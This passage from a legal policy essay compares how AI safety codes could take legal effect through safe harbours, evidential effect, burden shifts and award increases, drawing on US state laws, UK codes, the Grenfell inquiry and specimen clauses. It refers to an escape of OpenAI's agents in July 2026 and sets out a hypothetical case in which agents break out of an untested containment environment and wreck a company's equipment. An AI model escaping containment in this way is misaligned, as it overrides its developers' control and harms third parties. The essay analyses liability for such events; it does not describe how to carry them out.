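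The customers then lose even if a jury would have thought the shop should have done more. They can still sue for breach of contract, because the defence covers only tort claims. The Act does not treat the lack of such a programme as evidence of carelessness, so a shop without one is no worse off than before. The Highway Code works the other way, because its statute gives special effect to a breach but not to compliance.

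The two sides can still argue about whether a business's programme was good enough to qualify for the protection, because what the programme must include depends on the business's size, complexity and resources and the sensitivity of its data. The defence mostly shifts the dispute from what a reasonable business would have done to whether the business reasonably followed its chosen framework.

Connecticut's 2021 law offers a smaller benefit. A business with a suitable cybersecurity programme can still lose the case and have to compensate its customers in full, but the court cannot add punitive damages unless the business was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. This is closer to the Acas Code because it affects only the amount awarded, although, unlike the Code, it can only help the defendant.

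California's SB 813, a bill State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, applied the Ohio approach to AI. Under an early version, the state's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications. A developer sued for personal injury or property damage would have had a defence if the model was certified when the harm happened. The developer would not have had to prove in court that its precautions were reasonable, because the certifier would already have judged them.

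The defence would have helped developers most in the cases where a code could most help a claimant. If a worm escaped from a test, as in the earlier example, the owner of a damaged machine might have strong evidence of careless containment and still lose because the model had a certificate. The result would depend on whether the certifier had examined how the developer ran its tests or only what the finished model could do.

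Texas has a much narrower defence in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A company can avoid liability if it shows that it both found its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk management framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so the defence protects companies from state penalties of up to $200,000 per violation but has no effect on a victim's negligence claim.

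The Texas defence also has little to do with accidents, because the Act mainly prohibits people from intentionally building or using AI for certain harmful purposes, such as unlawful discrimination or encouraging suicide. A company that intended one of these results is unlikely to have followed a careful risk management process and identified the problem itself.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 contained a similar defence for companies that discovered and corrected their own violations while following a recognised framework. The Act covered discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, and again only the attorney general could enforce it. Legislators postponed the Act in 2025 and replaced it in 2026 before it took effect, so there is no evidence from Colorado about how such a defence works in practice.

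### Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 is the leading American state law on frontier AI, but it does not give victims a new claim or developers a defence. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Kodama and Chen note that a developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, although the law also protects some employees who report dangers.

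SB 53 makes each company's promises binding but doesn't require every company to make the same ones. A developer that promises very little therefore has fewer promises to break. Bonta's case against OpenAI illustrates this weakness of relying on a company's own policies.

A victim might still be able to use SB 53 in a negligence claim. California courts presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a statute, the breach caused the injury, and the statute was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of injury. The defendant must then prove that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done. If a developer published a promise to isolate its test environment and did not keep it, a victim could argue that this presumption applies. A court might refuse to apply it, because SB 53 is largely about transparency and leaves enforcement of its penalties to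 the attorney general.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires more detailed frameworks than SB 53 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. It also leaves enforcement to the state. Illinois's 2026 frontier law follows the same approach.

Another Illinois proposal, SB 3444, would affect private claims much more. It would protect frontier developers from liability for critical harms, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements. Signing the EU's Code might then defeat an American victim's claim, although the EU never gave the Code that effect. Because the bill would protect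 even negligent developers, victims would lose the negligence claims that a code could otherwise strengthen.

A federal law could change all of these arrangements. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that, in September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care for developers, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text, so it was unclear whether victims could sue over a breach of the new duty, or whether they would lose existing state-law claims.

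### Do voluntary standards already have legal force?

Some researchers think a code could influence negligence claims without a new statute. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry weight because American courts judge defendants by reasonable practice. A claimant could therefore use NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to show what a careful developer would have done.

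The main example is a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs did not have one either, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not excuse poor testing by showing that its competitors tested just as badly.

The case establishes that common practice is not a defence. It is weaker support for the claim that a voluntary standard has legal force, because the court compared costs and did not apply a published standard. Kierans and colleagues themselves describe the NIST framework's legal weight only as "potential". The framework is also rather general, so a claimant would struggle to prove that a developer had breached advice to manage risks appropriately. Kierans and colleagues want NIST to add detailed templates and to require companies to document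 how they weigh risks, which would give a court more to use.

They also argue that good records can protect a careful developer. They cite research on the nuclear industry in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough documentation of governance could reduce a company's exposure to liability. This may be true of a company whose records show sensible decisions, but records of a danger that it ignored would increase its exposure.

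Kierans and colleagues suggest that developers might accept federal certification in return for a limit on their liability. They base the idea on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps liability for nuclear accidents in the United States at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Unlike a complete defence, a cap would leave victims with a claim, but Kierans and colleagues admit that it does not limit the harm an accident can do. Someone other than the developer would have to bear any loss above the cap.

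### Should following an industry standard protect a developer?

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy who worked briefly at the White House in 2025, has argued that companies that voluntarily follow industry standards should have an effective safe harbour. He thinks tort claims already cost businesses too much, and that judges and juries are badly placed to decide highly technical questions. He also worries that lawyers would gradually stretch liability meant for catastrophes to cover ordinary activities, and doubts that the threat of lawsuits makes companies much safer.

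A published reply to Ball objected that the law already gives compliance a sensible role. A company can cite an industry standard as evidence that it took care, but a jury can decide that the standard was inadequate. The critic wanted juries to keep this power because the companies that write industry standards have a financial interest in making them easy to meet, even if they act in good faith. The critic also thought it premature to make compliance conclusive before anyone knew what the standards would require.

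Ball prefers to settle more questions of responsibility by contract, but a bystander injured by an AI system usually has no contract with the developer. If the law protects a careless developer, the bystander bears a loss that the developer could have prevented much more easily. The critic accepted that litigation is expensive but thought this was a reason to make it cheaper, since legal costs usually burden a victim more than they burden an AI company.

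The two sides disagreed less about standards with public oversight. In 2025, Ball proposed that private bodies, authorised and supervised by government, certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. The critic had already said that a public-private arrangement looked much better than industry standards alone.

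Ball is right that a jury may struggle to judge how a company tested a model, which is a good reason to give the jury a sound standard. It is a weaker reason to prevent the jury from rejecting a bad one. Frontier models change quickly, so a company could comply with a standard that nobody had updated since its competitors discovered a new danger. Ball's doubts about whether liability works are harder to answer, and even his critic was somewhat sceptical that negligence claims do much to prevent rare catastrophes.

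### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 already makes compliance with a code a complete defence against enforcement by the regulator. The Act requires social media and search services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes recommending ways to do this. Section 49 treats a company as having complied with a duty if it takes the measures that a code recommends for that duty.

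Suppose an Ofcom code recommends five measures against fraud. A platform that takes all five cannot be fined for breaching the duty they relate to, even if its own research suggests that a sixth would prevent many more scams. Fines under the Act can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The platform can use other measures instead, but it must record what they are and explain how they satisfy the duty.

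Section 50 also gives the codes the same evidential effect as codes on industrial relations. The stronger protection in section 49 applies only to duties under the Act, so if a user had a valid negligence claim, a court could still find that the code's measures were not enough.

A regulator writes these codes and Parliament can reject them, which answers much of the objection to letting an industry set its own standards. Dangers that the regulator fails to foresee remain a problem, because Ofcom can add a measure to its code later but cannot penalise a company for not having taken it earlier.

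### What the British government plans for AI

The government has no equivalent plan for frontier AI. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's legislative programme, contained no AI bill, according to SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in November that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, still depends on developers' voluntary cooperation.

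The nearest opportunity is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government carried over from the previous session. It would expand security rules for essential services and the technology companies that supply them, and let ministers issue a code of practice explaining how to comply. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told MPs in February that courts and regulators would have to consider the code as evidence. A company that ignored it would not automatically have broken the law, but might need to explain why its own approach was good enough.

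Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman, thought this made the code "binding in all but name". He compared it with the Mental Health Act code, which he said people may depart from only for cogent reasons. Narayan replied that the code would describe some ways of complying but not the only ones, and offered to write to MPs about the case law (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 36*, 2026). Spencer's description is too strong if courts treat the new code like the industrial relations codes, which they must consider but need not follow. But a cautious company might well treat the code as binding to avoid having to explain why it departed from it.

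The government brought AI into the Bill with an amendment tabled on 19 October 2026. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and consultation and secondary legislation will follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. A developer could fall within the rules as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

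Smith opposes the amendment and may be describing the broadest reading of its powers. If later regulations imposed security duties on AI developers, the Bill's code could explain how to meet them, and Britain would have an AI code with evidential effect. The code would probably cover cyber security much better than other severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. The Bill was still going through Parliament in late November, when MPs considered changes from the House of Lords, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

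Ministers have given different impressions of what might follow. On 12 October Narayan, who by then attended cabinet as AI minister, promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) to "legislate wherever necessary" but added that the government would not rely on law alone. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a new law on frontier AI and said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. He feared that Britain might lose access to the best models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

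Some evidence supports Reynolds's concern, but it does not suggest that companies would abandon the British market. Smith cites research finding that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The EU's stricter rules may explain some of the difference between the UK and the EU. Developers still released most models on time in both places, and the UK had delays although it had no frontier AI law.

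### How each scheme fits the designs

| Scheme | Closest design | Who gains | What they must show | Claims or proceedings affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Burden shift before a regulator, with some effect on fines | Developers that sign | That they follow the Code; others must show adequate alternatives | Commission enforcement only |
| Ohio, 2018 | Safe harbour | Businesses that hold personal data | A written programme that they followed and that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework | Tort claims over data breaches |
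| Connecticut, 2021 | Award adjustment, downwards only | Businesses that hold personal data | A suitable cybersecurity programme | Punitive damages over data breaches |
| California SB 813, early version | Safe harbour | Certified developers | A certificate at the time of the injury | Claims for injury or property damage |
| Texas, in force since January 2026 | Narrow safe harbour | Companies accused of violations | That they found the violation themselves and substantially followed a recognised framework | Attorney general's cases under the Act |
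| Colorado's 2024 Act, replaced before it took effect | Narrow safe harbour | Companies accused of violations | That they found and corrected the violation and followed a recognised framework | Attorney general's cases under the Act |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | None | The state, which can seek penalties | A breach of the law, which in California includes breaking the developer's own framework | State enforcement; possible indirect use in negligence claims |
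| Illinois SB 3444, proposed | Safe harbour | Frontier developers | Published safety documents and no intentional or reckless harm | Claims over critical harms |
| Ball's 2025 proposal | Safe harbour | Certified developers | Certification by an authorised private body | Tort claims over customers' misuse |
| Voluntary standards, as Kierans and colleagues describe them | Evidential effect without a statute | Either side | That the standard reflects reasonable care | Negligence claims |
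| Online Safety Act 2023 | Safe harbour before the regulator, plus evidential effect in court | Online services | That they took the measures the code recommends | Ofcom enforcement; evidence in other proceedings |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as MPs debated it in February 2026 | Evidential effect | Either side | That the code is relevant to whether a company met its security duties | Regulatory enforcement and court proceedings about those duties |

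## Who should write the code, and how is it kept up to date?

Safety codes have the strongest legal effect of the three British examples, and Parliament has the least control over them. An approved safety code can shift the burden of proof in a prosecution, but it does not have to be put before either House first.

### How Britain approves its codes

Under section 16 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, HSE can write a code itself or approve all or part of one that somebody else wrote. It consults the government departments and other bodies it considers appropriate, then asks the Secretary of State for consent. Once it has consent, it issues a written notice that identifies the code, the date the approval takes effect and the legal provisions the code covers. HSE follows the same steps to revise a code, and must also consult and get consent before withdrawing one.

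Acas follows a longer procedure, set out in the *Codes of Practice* chapter of the 1992 Act. It publishes a draft, considers the responses and sends the resulting draft to the minister, who must publish reasons if they reject it. If the minister approves the draft, it goes before both Houses, and either can block it within 40 days. On a few subjects, such as time off for union duties, both Houses must vote in favour. Both must also vote in favour of any new code that a minister writes under that chapter, such as the one on "fire and rehire".

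The Transport Secretary can revise the Highway Code after consulting whichever representative organisations they think fit. Section 38 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* then gives either House 40 days to block the changes. This stage isn't required for changes that only reflect new legislation. Acas can skip the public consultation for similar updates, but must still wait the 40 days.

| Code | Who writes it | Who must agree | Parliament's role |
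|---|---|---|---|
| Approved safety codes | HSE, or another body whose code HSE approves | Secretary of State | None |
| Acas Code | Acas | Secretary of State | Either House can block it within 40 days |
| Highway Code | Transport Secretary | Nobody else | Either House can block changes within 40 days |

The 2022 Highway Code changes took 18 months from the start of consultation to taking effect, and Parliament's stage took two of those months. The government began consulting in July 2020 and put the changes before Parliament on 1 December 2021, and they took effect on 29 January 2022. Acas published its draft of the 2009 Code in May 2008, eleven months before the final version took effect. HSE's codes have no parliamentary stage, but HSE has not revised them especially often. Its legionella code dates from 1991 and was only in its fourth edition by 2013.

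Most of the delay therefore comes from drafting, consulting and deciding. If work on a revision had begun in July 2026, in response to the escape of OpenAI's agents that month, the new version would take effect in June 2027 on Acas's timetable and in January 2028 on the Highway Code's. Developers would probably have released several new models by then.

### How the EU wrote its AI code

The EU took a little over nine months to write its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The European Commission's AI Office opened the process on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups. Independent experts, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the working groups and wrote the text. They published drafts in November, December and March, and the final version on 10 July 2025. That was two months after the deadline in the AI Act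 and only about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect.

The list of risks narrowed during drafting. The first draft included large-scale discrimination among the main risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess, but the third draft moved it to an optional list. The final safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

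Campaign groups blamed the shorter list on lobbying by developers, who had their own workshops with the chairs. The shorter list also had a legal basis, arguably, because the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can also cause discrimination. The drafts don't show which explanation mattered more. Companies did not get everything they wanted either, since Meta refused to sign the final code.

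Nine months is fast for a document of this scope, but the chairs were explaining duties that were already law. A British code would take longer if Parliament also had to create the underlying duty.

### The warning from Grenfell Tower

Guidance can fall behind technology with fatal results. On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) found that the fire spread so quickly mainly because of the building's new cladding, aluminium panels with a polyethylene core.

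Building regulations required the external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", considering the building's height, use and position. Approved Document B, the government's fire safety guidance, described ways to achieve this. Under section 7 of the *Building Act 1984*, the guidance had legal effect only as evidence. If a builder is accused of breaking the regulations, departing from the guidance tends to establish liability and following it tends to disprove liability, though a builder could follow the guidance and still break the law. Under the Highway Code's rule, compliance has no special effect.

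The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that construction professionals "routinely regarded the statutory guidance as containing a definitive statement" of the legal requirements. It considered this inevitable when guidance uses prescriptive language without clearly warning readers that it is not definitive. Many professionals disliked the regulations' broad wording and wanted to be told what to do. Many also lacked the competence to work out which materials would satisfy a word like "adequately".

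One route in the guidance required the outer surface of a tall building's walls to meet a rating called Class 0 or a European equivalent. A separate provision restricted combustible insulation. Neither covered the core of a cladding panel, so a panel with a highly combustible plastic core could still meet the surface rating. The inquiry concluded that Class 0 had never been an appropriate standard for such panels, although many in the industry believed a Class 0 panel was safe on any building.

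The guidance also relied on an outdated assumption that a fire would rarely spread far beyond the flat where it started, so most residents could safely stay put. This was reasonable for a bare concrete tower, but not once builders began covering towers with combustible materials. Apart from the expert witnesses, nobody who gave evidence, including officials from the responsible department, appeared to have recognised the effect of this change. The government amended the 2006 edition in 2007, 2010 and 2013 without correcting the problem, so regular revision was not enough.

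These flaws explain only part of the disaster, and better guidance would have helped only if people had followed it. The insulation boards at Grenfell did not comply with even the existing guidance, and most witnesses involved in the design either thought they had followed the Class 0 route or did not know which route they had used. The inquiry criticised many of the organisations responsible for the work.

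Industry guidance changed faster, but it could be loosened as quickly as it was tightened. In June 2014 the Building Control Alliance, which represents those who check building work, warned that a material with a good surface rating can still be combustible. The same note suggested a new way to show compliance, in which a testing body would assess a wall from existing test data without testing it. A year later the alliance said that any "suitably qualified fire specialist" could write such an assessment, without saying what qualifications were needed. Nobody used this method at Grenfell.

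The inquiry wanted the government to overhaul the fire guidance and revise it at least once a year. It also wanted the guidance drafted cautiously, so that people who followed it could be highly confident of meeting the law. Every section was to warn that following the guidance might still not be enough to comply.

The government accepted these recommendations but has been slow to carry them out. According to its *Progress report September 2026* (2026), the overhaul and the warnings were still in progress two years later. A consultation on the fire guidance drew more than 500 responses, and the regulator expected to make recommendations by March 2027. The government had promised interim findings from a wider review of building guidance by summer 2025 but had still not published them in September 2026. According to the *Progress report May 2026* (2026), that review was due to finish in 2027,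 ten years after the fire. The government had updated the fire guidance several times since 2017, so residents were not relying on the old text all that time, but this is still a very slow response to a known failure.

### Stable outcomes with a technical annex

A frontier AI code could separate the outcomes it requires from the methods of achieving them. The main text might require a developer to prevent a model under test from reaching outside systems without permission. A technical annex could describe how to isolate the test environment, what to monitor and when to stop the test. A regulator could then change the annex in weeks without rewriting the main text, which might last for years.

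British law already allows something similar. Under section 15 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, safety regulations can refer to a technical document "as revised or re-issued from time to time", so each new edition applies without a minister amending the regulations.

But the building rules already had this structure, and it did not protect Grenfell's residents. The regulations set a broad outcome, the guidance described methods, and the guidance relied on technical ratings and tests. People treated the most specific layer as the whole requirement. AI developers might do the same if an annex classed a model as safe to release when it scored below a certain level on a hacking test. A developer could pass the test and overlook a new ability that the test did not measure.

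Frontier developers have less excuse than many builders for doing only what the annex describes, because they employ people who can judge whether a method works. But they also have commercial reasons to do no more than that, especially if a competitor is about to release a model.

To reduce this risk, each entry in the annex could state its assumptions and carry the warning that the inquiry wanted for building guidance. For example, a method of isolating a model might depend on the model being unable to find unknown flaws in the isolation software. If a test showed that the model could find them, developers would know that the method was no longer enough, even before the regulator wrote a replacement.

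Entries could also expire after, say, six months unless the regulator renewed them. Once an entry expired, a developer would have to show that it had achieved the outcome in the main text by some other method. Expiry would make the law less predictable and might make some developers overcautious, but an expired entry would not lend official support to a method that no longer worked.

The regulator should also be able to suspend a bad entry immediately. HSE cannot do this with an approved code, because it must consult and get the minister's consent before withdrawing approval. Removing a method usually needs less deliberation than adding one, since the developer must still achieve the same outcome.

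Someone must be responsible for noticing when an entry is out of date, because otherwise the power to change the annex quickly is useless. The inquiry recommended a chief construction adviser whose duties would include monitoring the building regulations and guidance, and the government expected to appoint a permanent one by the end of 2026. An AI code would need a similar post, with access to incident reports and test results.

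### How to limit the developers' influence

Developers know more than anyone else about how their models behave, so a regulator that excluded them would probably write a worse code. But developers benefit from easy requirements, and from requirements that suit their own existing methods better than those of their competitors. This can lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates.

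HSE can approve codes written by others, which suggests a sensible division of labour for frontier AI. Developers could propose technical methods, and a public body could accept, change or reject them. The public body would need its own experts, since otherwise it would have little basis for rejecting anything.

The inquiry recommended that bodies advising on building guidance include academics as well as practitioners, and people who had not served on similar bodies before. The government says it has completed this reform. For AI, the same approach would bring in security researchers and people from industries that could be attacked. Many academics who study frontier models receive money or computing access from the developers, and they would need to disclose this.

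An AI regulator could also be required to publish its reasons whenever it weakened a draft provision, as the minister must when rejecting an Acas draft. If it published the developers' comments as well, outsiders could judge whether the developers had offered evidence or only complained about the cost. Such a record would have made it easier to assess the EU's decision to move discrimination to an optional list.

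Developers can also benefit from delays in updating the code, because an old requirement may be easier to meet than a new one. Expiry dates reverse this incentive, because a developer that wanted to keep relying on an entry would have to persuade the regulator to renew it.

### When should Parliament approve a code?

The case for parliamentary approval is stronger when the code has more legal effect. If a code is only evidence, a court can disregard a bad provision, as it could with a foolish rule in the Highway Code. But if the code shifts the burden of proof, a bad provision could decide the case. A code that affects private claims may also deprive a victim of compensation or impose a cost on a company, and people who lose rights this way can reasonably expect elected representatives to have approved the code.

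HSE's codes are hard to reconcile with this principle. The best defence is that Parliament enacted the burden shift and that employers can still prove they complied by other means. The minister who consents to each code also answers to Parliament. Even so, HSE can change the legal position considerably without Parliament voting on the code. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry notes that approved codes supported the construction safety regulations of 1994 and 2007, but that HSE published only ordinary guidance for the 2015 regulations that replaced them. Prosecutors therefore had no approved code for the new regulations to trigger the burden shift in section 17.

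Both Houses should vote on the main text of a frontier AI code that affected private claims. This might add about two months, based on the Highway Code's timetable. The annex could take effect at once, and either House could cancel an entry later. The Act should also prevent the regulator from using the annex to add new outcomes.

That boundary would not always be clear. Parliament might approve an outcome such as "keep the risk of serious cyberattacks low", and the regulator might then define "low" with a figure in the annex. That figure could matter more to a victim's claim than anything Parliament had debated. Figures that set how much risk is acceptable should therefore be in the main text, and the annex should cover how to measure that risk.

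### Which edition applies?

A driver's mistake and the accident it causes usually happen within seconds of each other, so courts can use the Highway Code in force at the time. With AI, several years may separate a careless decision from the harm. If a developer trains a model in 2027 and releases it in 2028, and the model helps cause an accident in 2031, the code might have changed many times by then.

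The fairest rule is to judge each decision by the edition in force when the developer made it. The 2027 edition would apply to the training and the 2028 edition to the release. Section 17 of the 1974 Act similarly excludes codes approved after the alleged offence. A later edition might help to establish what people had learned by 2031, but the developer could not have broken advice written after it acted.

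The 2031 edition could still matter if the developer was running the model on its own servers. The developer could have added new safeguards or withdrawn the model, so a claimant could use that edition to challenge its decision to keep offering the model unchanged. If the developer had published the model for anyone to download in 2028, it could not have recalled every copy, so the 2028 edition would matter much more.

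Parliament has already had to adjust this rule for buildings. The *Building Act 1984* originally referred to the guidance approved at the time of the alleged breach. Since June 2022 in England, section 7 has referred to the guidance approved for whichever legal provision applies to the work. When builders may finish a project under older regulations, the guidance for those regulations can therefore still apply after newer rules have taken effect for other projects.

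Copying that approach for AI would give developers certainty, but it could leave an old model on an old standard indefinitely. Building law allows a similar result for existing buildings. Someone who alters a building generally does not have to bring it up to current standards, as long as the work does not make its compliance worse. But a developer can usually restrict or withdraw a model on its own servers for much less than it costs to rebuild a tower.

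A new edition should therefore say which provisions apply to existing models and from what date. The order that brings an Acas code into force can include transitional rules, and an AI regulator could use the same method to give developers, say, three months to add a new safeguard. The regulator would also need to keep a dated copy of every version of the annex, and developers would need to record which version they used for each major decision. Otherwise, a court in 2031 might not be able to establish what the code required in a particular week of 2027.

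## How would each of the three designs work for frontier AI?

Suppose a code tells frontier AI developers to check that an isolated test environment will contain their agents before giving them hacking tools. A developer skips this containment test to save time. The agents get out, enter the network of a logistics company that has never dealt with the developer, and ruin its control equipment, at a cost of £40 million. The case is hypothetical, but it resembles the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. All the odds below are illustrative.

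This example assumes that the whole loss is property damage and the profit lost directly because of it, which English law allows the company to recover. The company sues for negligence. It has a 50% chance of proving that the developer was careless and, if it does, a 70% chance of proving causation. Its overall chance of winning is therefore 35%, and the claim is worth £14 million on average.

If the code has evidential effect, the company can cite the skipped test as evidence of carelessness. Suppose this raises its chance of proving carelessness from 50% to about 71%. Its overall chance of winning is then 50%, which makes the claim worth £20 million.

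With a burden shift, the court must treat the developer as careless unless the developer proves it took reasonable care in some other way. This developer did nothing in place of the test, so only causation remains in doubt. The company's chance of winning rises to 70%, so the claim is worth £28 million.

An award adjustment leaves the chance of winning at 35%. If the court adds the full 25%, the award rises to £50 million and the claim is worth £17.5 million. The increase would have to be about 43% to match the evidential effect in this case, and 100% to match the burden shift.

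A real claimant might have a better chance of success. Freshfields reports that the UKJT, in its final statement, thought it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

### Three harder cases

The designs do much less in some other cases. The table gives the average value of the claims in each.

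| Case | No legal effect | Evidential effect | Burden shift | 25% increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed containment, £40 million loss | £14 million | £20 million | £28 million | £17.5 million |
| Misuse by a criminal, £40 million loss | £3.2 million | £3.6 million | £4 million | £4 million |
| Breach found before any harm | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| £50 billion catastrophe, developer with £10 billion | £3.5 billion | £5 billion | £7 billion | £3.5 billion |

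In the misuse case, the developer releases a model without testing its safeguards as the code requires, and a criminal uses it to attack the logistics company. To win, the company must prove that the developer was careless, that better safeguards would have changed the model's answers, and that the criminal could not have carried out the attack without those answers. Suppose its chances of proving these are 80%, 25% and 40%. Its overall chance of winning is then 8%. Even if shifting the burden of proof guaranteed a finding of carelessness, that chance would rise only to 10%.

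The company might not get that far, because the UKJT compared AI developers with knife manufacturers, who are not generally liable when a criminal stabs someone. It thought a developer might be liable if its AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards. *AI liability*, an analysis of the statement by the law firm A&O Shearman, says the UKJT thought it "not impossible" that such a developer had created a "source of danger", but expected such cases to be rare. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison with knives, since misusing a model could cause far more serious and widespread harm. A code could strengthen a victim's case by naming dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they need.

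A different rule on causation, such as the presumption in the EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive, would help more than any of the three designs. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* (2022), the presumption would have applied to systems outside the "high-risk" category only if the court thought the causal link excessively difficult to prove. If a similar rule raised the 25% in this example to 100%, the claim would be worth £12.8 million. The company would still have to prove that the criminal needed the model's answers.

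Parliament could also make developers liable for misuse that adequate security would have prevented. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators are already liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate. But this liability would be new for AI developers, so a code that only adjusts existing claims could not create it.

If an employee reports the skipped containment test before any agents escape, there is no claim to adjust. The threat of damages might have persuaded the developer to run the test, but it gives nobody the power to stop the experiment now. Shifting the burden of proof could still help in a prosecution if Parliament made it an offence for developers to expose people to such risks, as the 1974 Act does for employers.

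In the catastrophe case, the odds are the same as for the failed containment, but the developer can pay only £10 billion of the £50 billion loss. The 25% increase therefore adds nothing. The burden shift doubles victims' expected recovery to £7 billion, but this is still less than the £17.5 billion they could expect, without any code effect, from a developer that could pay in full.

Compulsory insurance would reduce this gap. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites evidence from environmental liability that it can improve outcomes.

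A £5 billion policy would raise the value of the claims with a burden shift to £10.5 billion. It would still leave £35 billion of the loss uncovered, and such a policy might be hard to get. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers usually cap their liability and might find unprecedented catastrophes impossible to insure.

### A clause for each design

In the specimen clauses below, "covered developer" means a company that trains models above a threshold set by ministers, and its parent company. Including the parent would stop a group from putting its riskiest tests in a subsidiary with no assets.

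A clause giving the code evidential effect could read:

> (1) Failing to observe the code does not by itself make a person liable to any proceedings.
>
> (2) In civil or criminal proceedings, the court must take into account any provision of the code that it considers relevant.
>
> (3) Any party may rely on a person's breach of that provision as tending to establish liability, or on a person's observance of it as tending to disprove liability.

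Subsection (2) borrows from the law on industrial relations codes, so a judge could not ignore a relevant provision. Subsection (3) adapts the Highway Code's rule but also gives weight to compliance, as the law on building guidance does. It leaves out the part of the Highway Code's rule under which a claimant's breach can reduce liability, because a code for developers would contain no rules for victims to follow.

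Because the effect is mild, the clause can cover every type of claim and defendant. A start-up below the threshold could explain to the court why a provision written for a large company did not suit it. The clause needs no separate tests for whether a breach was unreasonable or whether the defendant used equivalent means, because the court can consider both when deciding how much weight to give the breach.

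Some people would want compliance to protect developers more. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care as an alternative to a safe harbour, and it could cover all tort claims. The presumption is much better for victims than a safe harbour, because they could still win by proving that a careful developer would have done more. It might not change much in an English negligence claim, where the claimant already has to prove carelessness, but it could stop a court from inferring carelessness from the accident alone. The specimen clause does not include this presumption, because a developer that followed the code might have known of a danger that the code did not cover.

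The burden shift needs tighter limits:

> (1) This section applies where a person sues a covered developer in negligence for death, injury or damage to property that an AI model caused.
>
> (2) If the claimant proves that the developer failed to follow a designated provision of the code, the court must treat the developer as having failed to take reasonable care in the matter that the provision covers.
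>
> (3) Subsection (2) does not apply if the developer proves that it took reasonable care in that matter by other means.
>
> (4) The claimant must still prove that the developer's failure caused the harm.

Unlike section 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, this clause shifts the burden of proof only in civil claims, which avoids the dispute about the presumption of innocence. It covers the kinds of harm that negligence law already compensates. Only covered developers bear the burden, because they hold the records of their own tests and can afford to keep them.

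The burden shifts only for designated provisions, which should be precise enough for a developer to know whether it has complied. "Run a containment test before giving agents hacking tools" could qualify, but "take appropriate precautions" is too vague. The claimant does not have to prove that the breach was unreasonable, because a developer with a good reason for departing from the code can rely on subsection (3).

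Subsection (3) follows the British approach to equivalent means. The Queensland approach would be simpler to apply if the code described a minimum, but it would raise the legal standard wherever the code went beyond that. Under either version, a developer that followed the code could still lose if the claimant proved carelessness in the ordinary way.

The third clause adjusts the award:

> (1) This section applies where a court awards damages against a covered developer for harm that an AI model caused.
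>
> (2) If the developer unreasonably failed to observe a provision of the code that is relevant to the claim, the court may increase the award by up to 25% if it considers this just and equitable.
>
> (3) The size of the award is not in itself a reason to choose a lower percentage.

This clause extends beyond negligence because increasing the award is also useful in strict liability claims. The breach must be unreasonable, as under the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*. A developer that used an equally good method would normally have acted reasonably, so the clause does not mention equivalent means. Compliance protects the developer from the increase but not from the award.

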